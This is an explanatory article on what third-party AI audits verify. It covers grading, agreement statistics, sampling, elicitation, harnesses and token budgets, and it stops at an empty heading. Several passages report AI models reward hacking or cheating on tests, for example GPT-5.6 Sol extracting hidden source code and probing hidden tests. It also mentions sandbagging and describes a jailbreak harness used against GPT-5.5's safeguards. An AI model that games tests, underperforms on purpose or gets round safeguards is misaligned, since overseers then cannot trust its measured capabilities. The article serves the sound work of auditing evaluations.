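# What third-party AI audits verify and what they certify

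## What an audit is, and how an AI test produces a result

In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer systematically examines evidence about a stated claim or requirement and reports a conclusion. Outsiders have long examined company accounts and consumer products in this way, but auditing artificial intelligence is much newer. AI audits usually examine a developer's claim about its own model, such as that the model gives little help to a cyberattacker or that the filters around it block most harmful requests. Developers often publish such claims, with the test results behind them, in reports called system cards.

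An outsider can check this kind of claim at several points, and different checks support different conclusions. Recounting the passes in a test shows whether the developer added correctly, but not whether the test was hard enough. People use "audit" to mean either recounting the results or assessing the test itself.

In an invented example, a developer says that its Model M is below its cyber capability threshold, which is solving 30% of tasks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will take further measures. An evaluator gave the model one attempt at each of 200 tasks, with 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. The evaluator's grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) passed 44 of the attempts, or 22%.

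### The parts of an audit

ICAEW's *The five elements*, a short guide from a British accountancy institute, lists three parties to an audit: a practitioner who gives the conclusion (the auditor), a responsible party who answers for the information under examination (the auditee), and the intended users of the report (its readers). Model M's developer is the auditee. The readers might be customers, an insurer or a government, and at least one of them must be someone other than the auditee. The evaluator who ran the 200 tasks is separate from these three parties, and the auditor examines the evaluator's work as part of the audit.

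ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and has no user interest in that object. The provider is the first party, and a customer checking a supplier is a second party. An external consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first party, so a test that a contractor runs for an AI developer, under the developer's direction, is still a first-party test. *Conformity assessment* gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists statutory and regulatory audits under third party.

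IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), an international standard for assurance work outside company accounts, separates the underlying subject matter from the information about it. This distinction matters a great deal for AI. Model M's ability to carry out cyberattacks is subject matter, and the measured figure of 22% is information. Readers mostly care about the ability, but an auditor may conclude that the information is free of material misstatement, which means that it does not differ in any way that matters from what a proper measurement against the criteria would have given.

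The same standard classifies audits by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, another party measures the subject matter and the auditor examines the result, as when an auditor goes through the evaluator's 44 passes. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring, for example by giving Model M cyber tasks of the auditor's own and reporting how many it solved.

Criteria are the standards, rules or claims against which the auditor judges the evidence. ISO allows almost any stated requirement to be used as a criterion, including laws, contracts, industry standards and an organisation's own policies. When the criteria come from law, auditors often say "compliance" instead of "conformity". ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The 30% threshold for Model M is a criterion that the auditee wrote for itself. Auditors may use such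 criteria, but readers may learn little from the result, even when the auditor confirms the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, gives the example of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deployment.

Evidence is any verifiable information relevant to the criteria. Brundage and colleagues list several dozen possible sources of evidence about an AI developer, including direct queries to the model, test logs, scoring rubrics, records of computing use, board minutes and interviews with staff. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion. A scope statement in the report describes what the auditor examined, what it left out, which criteria it used, and when it carried out the examination.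 The report may also give a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor claims in its conclusion.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit, certification

Brundage and colleagues offer working definitions of the first four words. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Running 200 cyber tasks on Model M is an evaluation. Verification is determining whether one specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the claim that the grader passed 44 attempts. Assessment is the loosest term and covers any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both, whether it is rigorous or informal and whether or not the assessor has access to confidential information. For example, a journalist who spends an afternoon testing a public chatbot is making an assessment.

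An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. By their definition, a qualified party works systematically from evidence, examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets applicable standards, or both. The definition therefore covers both an auditor who checks a single number and one who measures a whole company against a standard.

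Certification comes from the older field of product and management standards. ISO/IEC define it as third-party attestation, which means that a third party issues a statement about an object, based on a decision, that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A certificate is therefore issued only when the certifier decides that the requirements have been met, whereas an audit can also report that they have not. Requirements must also be stated before anyone can certify against them, so "certified safe" is meaningless unless readers can find out which requirements the certifier applied. ISO/IEC add that the statement does not by itself give any legal guarantee.

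Applied to Model M, the five words come apart like this:

| Activity | What it would look like for Model M |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Running the 200 tasks and recording how many Model M solves |
| Verification | Confirming one claim, such as the total of 44 passes |
| Assessment | Any examination that involves evaluation, verification or both |
| Audit | An independent body systematically examines evidence for "below the threshold" and reports a conclusion |
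| Certification | A third party formally states that Model M meets a named standard |

The field uses these terms inconsistently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement that draws on that test, documents and interviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology, and "assurance" for examining both the technology and the developer's processes. It notes that earlier writers used "audit" for nearly all of that work. A reader who sees any of these words in a press release therefore has to check what the third party did.

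ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which writers on AI seldom do. Verification can apply to claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist. Validation means confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible for that use. "The grader passed 44 of 200" is a claim about an existing result. "Model M is below the threshold" sounds like one too, but people who rely on it want to know what the model will do once others have it.

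### The chain from model to judgement

A figure such as 22% comes from a series of choices and records, each based on the previous one and made without re-examining it.

The first link is the model, in a particular version and with particular safeguards, such as filters and monitors. One product name can cover several variants. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the production model, which has all its safeguards in place, from low-mitigation variants that developers can give testers so that refusals do not distort a capability test. The choice of variant affects the score, because refusing a hacking task counts as failing it, even if the model could have done it.

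The next component is the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model works on a task. The harness was simple when testers only put questions to a chatbot and marked the answers. Current models work through tasks over many steps, running commands and reading the output, and the harness determines which tools they have and how much of their earlier work they can still see. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattack exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during long runs, so a tester using a harness without compaction would have recorded a lower score for the same model.

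The third link is the budget, which consists of a cap on tokens and a number of attempts. The cap limits how much the model can read and write in each attempt. OpenAI cite a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at 100 million. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a task one time in ten may still be useful to an attacker who can try ten times.

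The fourth element is the set of tasks, which stand in for some wider ability. The Frontier Model Forum, a body whose members are AI developers, asks whether "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string, test real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. A task can also be impossible because a file is missing, or far too easy because its solution is posted online and the model can browse.

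Once the model, harness, budget and tasks are in place, the evaluator runs the attempts, and each produces a transcript of what the model did and wrote. The Model M test had 200 tasks with one attempt each, so it should have produced 200 transcripts. Transcripts are the fifth link and the first record of what the model did with each task. An outsider can review them months later without access to the model.

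The grader gives each attempt a score, here a pass or a fail, based on the transcript or the final state of the test environment. Graders may reject a correct solution that took an unexpected form, or accept an attempt that passed by reward hacking, a shortcut that does not show the ability being tested. Such errors can change a result substantially. According to OpenAI, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found reward hacking among the successes and METR stopped counting those runs.

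The seventh link, the total, is mostly arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to do with attempts that crashed and tasks that turned out to be impossible. Dropping failed attempts from the count raises the percentage even though the model has solved no more tasks.

The last link is the judgement. The threshold is 30%, or 60 of the 200 tasks, and Model M passed 44, or 22%, so the developer says "below the threshold". This link needs a reason to think that the threshold and the test refer to the same thing, which the earlier links do not supply. If the developer chose 30% with a different set of tasks or a larger budget in mind, the two percentages can't be compared directly, however carefully the evaluator counted.

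### Where an auditor enters

An auditor can start at any of these links. It can then redo every later step. For example, an auditor that has re-scored the transcripts can easily recalculate the total. But it must trust the earlier steps unless it checks them too. Suppose the evaluator accidentally tested the wrong version of Model M. An auditor that re-grades all 200 transcripts correctly will have an accurate score for the wrong version, and the grading may not reveal the mistake.

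| The auditor's work | What the auditor takes on trust, unless it checks further |
|---|---|
| Recounts the passes | Every pass and fail, and everything before them |
| Re-grades the transcripts | That the transcripts are genuine and complete; the model, harness, budget and tasks behind them |
| Runs the same tasks again | That the developer supplied the right model; that the tasks and the budget suit the claim |
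| Reviews the argument from results to judgement | That the tests ran as the documents describe and gave the results reported |

The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways an outside assessor can confirm a developer's work. In replication, the assessor re-runs some or all of the tests. In a methodology review, the assessor studies whether the tests are designed to measure what the developer says they measure, without running them. In a holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. A developer could truthfully report an "independent review" after any one of these. The Forum's account does not cover the wider practice of AI auditing or assessments of regulatory compliance.

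The facts given so far for Model M are the number of tasks, attempts and passes, the token budget, and the threshold. Outsiders don't yet know which version the evaluator tested, with which safeguards or in what harness, how the evaluator chose the tasks, or how it graded a pass or a fail. Yet the developer makes its claim about the model as a whole, without limiting it to a budget of 2 million tokens or a single attempt. What would an auditor have to check before endorsing the words "below the threshold"?

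## Checking an evaluator's scores

The grading is the easiest part of the Model M claim for an outsider to check. The auditor takes the recorded attempts as given and checks whether the evaluator graded and totalled them correctly. To do this, the auditor needs only the transcripts, the rules the grader followed, and the original pass or fail for each attempt.

### Re-grading the transcripts

The auditor starts by obtaining every transcript, including those of attempts that crashed or that the evaluator ran again. Model M should have 200, but receiving 200 does not prove that the set is complete, because an evaluator that made 230 attempts could leave out 30. *Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends keeping full logs and labelling each run as debugging,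 development or final test. The labels help an auditor tell whether a discarded run was a trial of the software or a result the evaluator didn't like. If a language model did the grading, the guidance recommends keeping its logs too, so that an auditor can see why the grader passed an attempt.

The auditor then decides how many transcripts to re-grade. If it can't read them all, it should draw separate random samples of passes and failures itself instead of accepting a sample from the evaluator. Model M's developer claims a low score, so the dangerous mistakes are successful attempts that the grader marked as failures. An auditor short of time should therefore spend most of it on the failures. If the developer were advertising a high score, the passes would deserve more attention.

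Whoever re-grades should do so without seeing the original result, because a person who knows that an attempt failed may look for the reason. The auditor then compares the two sets of grades and settles the disagreements.

Re-grading also means examining how the model got its answer. A grader that only checks whether the model returned the right hidden string will pass a model that found the string in a file left accessible by mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR handles this problem in its own tests. METR runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs per model. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. Unflagged runs keep their automatic scores, so an outside auditor would want to sample some of those too.

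For Model M, the auditor re-grades all 200 attempts. It cancels four of the 44 passes because the model had read the answer from a file the evaluator had accidentally left in the test environment, which counts as a failure under the evaluator's written rules. It also overturns six of the 156 failures because the grader had rejected the model's correct string over a stray space. The new total is 44 − 4 + 6 = 46 passes, or 23%, still well short of the 60 needed to reach the threshold.

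The evaluator had graded ten attempts wrongly, but the total changed by only two. A reader told only that the auditor confirmed the score to within one percentage point would not know that one grade in twenty was wrong.

### Measuring agreement between graders

The full comparison looks like this:

| | Auditor: pass | Auditor: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: pass | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Evaluator: fail | 6 | 150 | 156 |
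| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The two graders agreed on 190 of the 200 attempts, or 95%. They would often agree even by chance, because both marked most attempts as failures. A broken grader that marked every attempt as a failure would still agree with the auditor on 154 attempts, or 77%.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share to expect if each grader handed out its own number of passes at random. The evaluator passed 22% of attempts and the auditor 23%. By chance, both would pass an attempt 0.22 × 0.23 = 5.1% of the time and both would fail it 0.78 × 0.77 = 60.1% of the time, so p_e is 65.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.86. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The broken grader scores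 exactly 0.

Kappa does not show whether the evaluator's mistakes raised or lowered the number of passes. Suppose all ten disagreements had been successes that the evaluator marked as failures. Agreement would still be 95% and kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.87, but the corrected total would be 54 passes, or 27%. An auditor should therefore publish the table along with the kappa.

Agreement matters more when the grader is itself a language model, as it often is for answers that a simple program can't check. The International Network advises evaluators to compare such a grader's scores with human judgements on a representative sample. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments. The models fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom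 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Philosophical arguments are hard for any grader to score, much harder than judging whether Model M retrieved a hidden string. The finding is a reason to test a model grader on the kind of work it will grade, since good agreement on one kind may not carry over to another.

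Two automatic graders could also agree perfectly and both pass work that a person would reject. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when it evaluates their work as a whole than when it uses an algorithm.

### Re-grading only a sample

Suppose the auditor doesn't have time to check all 200 transcripts. It draws 50 of the 156 failures at random and finds that the evaluator graded every one correctly. The evaluator could still have graded some of the other 106 incorrectly.

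If a fraction p of the failures were wrong, the chance of drawing 50 correct ones would be about (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if n random checks turn up no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here 3/50 is 6%, and 6% of 156 failures is about nine tasks. (The rule assumes an unlimited supply of failures. An exact calculation for a pool of 156 gives seven.)

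Nine mistakes would not change the conclusion. The evaluator reported 44 passes, and nine more would make 53, or 26.5%, which is below the 60 passes needed to reach 30%. A sample of 50 with no errors is therefore enough to support "below 30%" on these transcripts. A sample of ten with no errors would not be enough, because the error rate could still be as high as 26%, or about 40 tasks, and 16 more passes would reach the threshold.

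About one time in eleven, a random sample of 50 failures would include none of the six mistakes that the full re-grade found. The auditor could then truthfully report finding no errors in the sample, but not that the full set of failures contained no errors.

### How far scoring has moved real results

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. Few of the tasks are very long. In a January revision, METR (2026) increased the number that it estimates would take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A strong model's estimate depends heavily on the grades on those few tasks, so re-scoring some of them can change the estimate by hours.

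OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which passes they disqualified for reward hacking, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 falls from about 13 hours to about 6 when the disqualified passes no longer count as successes. OpenAI doesn't say in its short account whether METR marked those attempts as failures or dropped them from the data.

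That detail made a large difference for a later model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

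| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three results come from the same set of runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, and it regards its tasks as unreliable for anything above 16 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the spread to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as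 a result.

In both cases METR re-scored its own tests, so neither was a third-party audit of scores, but they indicate how much such an audit could find.

Faulty tasks can distort a score even when the model behaves well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 so faulty that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required solution details that the problem did not call for. One problem's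 tests looked for a function called get_annotation, which the description never named, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Problems that a good model keeps failing will naturally include many broken ones. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may contain more.

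OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag were not reviewed as closely, so the true share could be higher.

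Some of these faults make a score too high. OpenAI found that some tests were loose enough for an incomplete fix to pass. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks those models pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

The audit also roughly compares models with people as checkers. The engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the fault categories that the agents had flagged. That figure measures agreement about faults in tasks rather than the grading of attempts, and it isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with Model M's kappa of 0.86. The agents were more lenient than the engineers, and an auditor who relied on them alone would have reported fewer broken tasks.

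OpenAI is an interested party. It sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and stalled scores are less embarrassing for it if the tests are faulty. It also selected the problems and organised the reviews. But it had created SWE-bench Verified and endorsed SWE-bench Pro, so the findings reflected badly on its own earlier work. It also reported an awkward fact about its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's recorded reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not. The model had apparently learned about it in training, and an auditor who saw only the finished code would have accepted the pass.

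Faulty tasks could affect Model M's result more than grading errors do. If 47 of its 200 tasks had been impossible and the auditor had dropped them, the model would have passed 46 of 153, or just over 30%. Those 47 tasks are 23.5% of the total, a smaller share than OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. The developer set its threshold at 30% of tasks without deciding whether impossible ones count, and an auditor can't settle that by re-grading.

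### When a model cheats

An audit of scores is supposed to find grading errors, but it is not obvious whether passing a cheating attempt counts as one. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on the answer.

It is reasonable to mark an attempt as a failure when the model cheats, because a model that uses a forbidden strategy has not done the task as set. But a failing score also implies that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and the transcript may not show whether that is true. If the developer is claiming that its model is not dangerous, every such failure helps the developer. In a hacking test, the cheating may even be evidence of the ability being tested, since a model that breaks into the grading software has shown some ability to hack.

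Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated can also distort its score. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks are easier than the original set and the score goes up. With Sol, discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks.

Whether the model took a shortcut is a question of fact that the auditor can often settle from the transcript, but how to count the attempt depends on a scoring rule. If the evaluator adopted the rule before seeing the results, a grade that breaks it is an error the auditor can correct. METR has a standard rule, so an auditor could confirm that 11.3 hours follows from it, even though METR doesn't trust the number as a measure of what Sol can do. If the evaluator had no rule, counting the attempts as failures is a choice, and the auditor should report the result under each alternative.

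Model M's score changes little with how its four cheating attempts are counted. It is 23% (46 of 200) if they count as failures, 25% (50 of 200) if they count as successes, and 23.5% (46 of 196) if they are discarded. All three are below 30%, so the developer's claim does not depend on the counting rule. For Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

### What the auditor can write about Model M

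After re-grading everything, the auditor is entitled to write this sentence:

> The evaluator gave us its records of 200 attempts by Model M. Under the evaluator's written scoring rules, 46 of these attempts (23%) pass, not 44 (22%) as it reported. The 23% pass rate is below 30%.

An auditor that re-graded only the 50 failures would have to make a weaker claim: "We re-graded a random 50 of the 156 failures and found no errors. At 95% confidence, no more than about nine of the 156 were misgraded."

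Neither auditor can write "Model M can solve only 23% of tasks like these." The transcripts don't show how the evaluator chose the 200 tasks. If the tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true figure between about 17% and 29%. The transcripts also record only a single attempt at each task, with a limit of 2 million tokens.

The audit also doesn't establish that the evaluator tested Model M correctly. The auditor relied on the evaluator's statements about the model version and the safeguards, and some of the 154 failures may be refusals.

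The auditor also can't endorse the developer's claim that "Model M is below its cyber capability threshold." The auditor would need to know which tests the evaluator ran and how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to succeed.

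## Checking how a model was elicited and tested

An auditor of test conditions checks which model the evaluator tested, with what safeguards, harness, budget and tasks, and whether these conditions fit the claim. Much of this work concerns elicitation, the evaluator's effort to draw out what the model can do.

Suppose the auditor of Model M doubts that 2 million tokens per task was enough and asks the evaluator to rerun the same 200 tasks with 20 million tokens each and a better harness, which uses compaction to preserve the model's earlier work. Model M now solves 74 tasks (37%), up from a corrected score of 46 (23%) on the first run and above the threshold of 60. The auditor re-grades the new transcripts too and finds no errors. The claim that Model M is below its threshold is therefore false, even though the first run's corrected scores were accurate.

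Re-grading the first run could not have shown this, because the model did fail in all 154 attempts graded as failures, and the transcripts end where the first budget ended. If 90 of those attempts had stopped at the token cap with the model still making progress, an alert auditor would have suspected that the cap was too low. But nobody could have told from the transcripts how many of the 90 would have succeeded with a higher cap.

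The developer could truthfully have said that Model M solves 23% of these tasks in one attempt, in a basic harness, with 2 million tokens. But the developer set its threshold at 30% of tasks without specifying a token limit, and an attacker could use more than 2 million tokens.

The second run changed the budget and the harness together, so it doesn't show which of them produced the 28 extra passes. The evaluator would have to change them one at a time to find out. The developer might want to know, but the claim about the threshold fails either way.

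### What the auditor checks

The table gives the effect of each error on a capability score like Model M's.

| Condition | Evidence that helps settle it | Effect of an error on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version identifiers in the test logs and the released product | Usually too low, if the evaluator had an early or degraded version |
| Safeguards | Configuration records; a run with the filters off | Too low, if filters blocked attempts |
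| Refusals | Transcripts; a run on a variant without refusal training | Too low |
| Harness and tools | The harness code; a run in a stronger harness | Too low, if the harness lacks something useful |
| Budget and attempts | The score plotted against tokens used | Too low, if the score was still rising |
| Prompts and fine-tuning | Records of every setting tried, and on which tasks | Too low with little effort; too high if the evaluator tuned on the scored tasks |
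| Contamination | Private tasks; checks for recall of task details | Too high |
| Sandbagging | Reasoning traces; fine-tuning; the model's internal signals | Too low |
| Isolation | Network logs; a connection test from inside the environment | Usually too high, if the model could look up answers |
| Unreported runs | Run logs compared with usage records | Either way, depending on which runs are missing |

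Most of these errors lower the score, which helps a developer that claims its model is not dangerous. An auditor checking a safety claim should therefore look hardest for anything that made the model perform below its ability.

### The model and its safeguards

Models with the same name can differ in ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A reader who saw only the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated what "Mythos Preview" could do.

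Outside evaluators usually work before release, while the developer may still be changing the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that even 20 working days may be long enough for the tested version to differ too much from the released one. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that what makes a proxy "sufficiently similar" to the released model is an open scientific question. An auditor can at least report whether the tested and released versions match.

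The right version of a model may also run badly because a provider set it up wrongly or compressed it to cut running costs, and the overall score may not reveal the problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare scores from a small early run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap.

Whether safeguards should be on during testing depends on the claim. Model M's developer is making a claim about ability, so the evaluator should turn the filters off and use a "helpful-only" variant, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. If the evaluator used the ordinary version, the auditor needs to count the refusals. With 20 refusals among the 154 failures, Model M's ability in the first run could be anywhere from 46 passes (23%) to 66 (33%), which includes values on both sides of the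 threshold. Only a new run without refusals would narrow that range. Some refusals are hard to spot because a model may stop early or return a partial answer without an explanation. The model's reasoning trace, the record of its intermediate reasoning, can help the auditor tell refusal from inability.

If the developer instead claims that its safeguards are strong, testers must leave them on and attack them competently. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The experts then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak throughout a long task. A tester who typed in one request at a time might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

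### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, both published on the same day: 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

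In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, "max" and "high", but a large gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
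|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's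 explanation.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, then compared Astra's 99.9% with an earlier 7.8% for Sol. The comparison was wrong because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. An auditor could have confirmed both scores without making the comparison valid.

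### How much the budget matters

The gain of up to 59% from a tenfold token budget, mentioned earlier, comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested models on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company's network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at different budgets. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget produced a similar gain, and AISI saw no plateau.

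The 59% gain is the largest, not a typical one. Some of the samples are also small, so the upward trend is clearer than the size of any one model's gain. In an AISI chart for the 32-step attack, for example, several models have 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security testing company Irregular, reports the same trend on shorter hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had mostly stopped improving at small budgets, so low caps hid little of their capability. Models released from November 2025 onwards keep improving at larger budgets, so a cap that was reasonable for older models may now hide a good deal of capability. AISI gives a hypothetical case much like Model M's, in which a model's success rate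 rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, crossing a capability threshold.

If the larger budget had produced all of Model M's improvement, and the score had risen with the logarithm of the budget, the score would have crossed 30% at about 6.3 million tokens, so the developer's claim would have been true with a budget of 6 million tokens but false with 7 million.

Other kinds of task respond differently. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave six models far more tokens than published tests normally allow on five sets of tasks outside cybersecurity:

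| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

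The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge varied greatly between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. SWE-Bench Pro's usual budget was already large, which may explain the small gain there. HealthBench's usual budget was tiny, yet extra tokens barely helped. No single minimum budget would suit all five tests, so an auditor should ask for the curve of score against tokens and check whether it has levelled off. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

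Their study also found that letting models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when the harness indicated whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. Such feedback may be realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone relying on a model's medical advice gets no such signal. The study counts a task as solved if any submission was right, and counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most of the tests. The auditor should check that the evaluator's rules on resubmission match how people would use the model.

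### Matching the set-up to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators divides claims into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each. The last column applies them to Model M.

| Kind of claim | Set-up that fits | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | "With the best set-up we could build, Model M solves fewer than 30% of the tasks" |
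| Controlled comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, in a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses | "Model M solves fewer tasks than our previous model" |
| Safeguard robustness | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question, within a stated budget | "Experts given two weeks could not get past Model M's filters" |

The evaluator's first run on Model M would have suited a controlled comparison with other models given the same harness and 2 million tokens, but the developer used it to support a claim about capability. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation in capability tests "a measurement failure" and says a report should present a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the token budget runs out.

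OpenAI also warns against the opposite mistake in safeguard tests, which is to give an attacker an unrealistically large budget. This may make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. The evaluator therefore has to judge what "strongest credible" means for real users and attackers, and the auditor has to examine the reasons for that judgement.

The guidance comes from OpenAI, whose own models are under test. The company asks evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its own product. That is a sensible minimum, since many users will work through Codex, but auditors shouldn't assume it is the strongest setup anyone has built. The guidance does not settle how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

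### Errors that make a score too high

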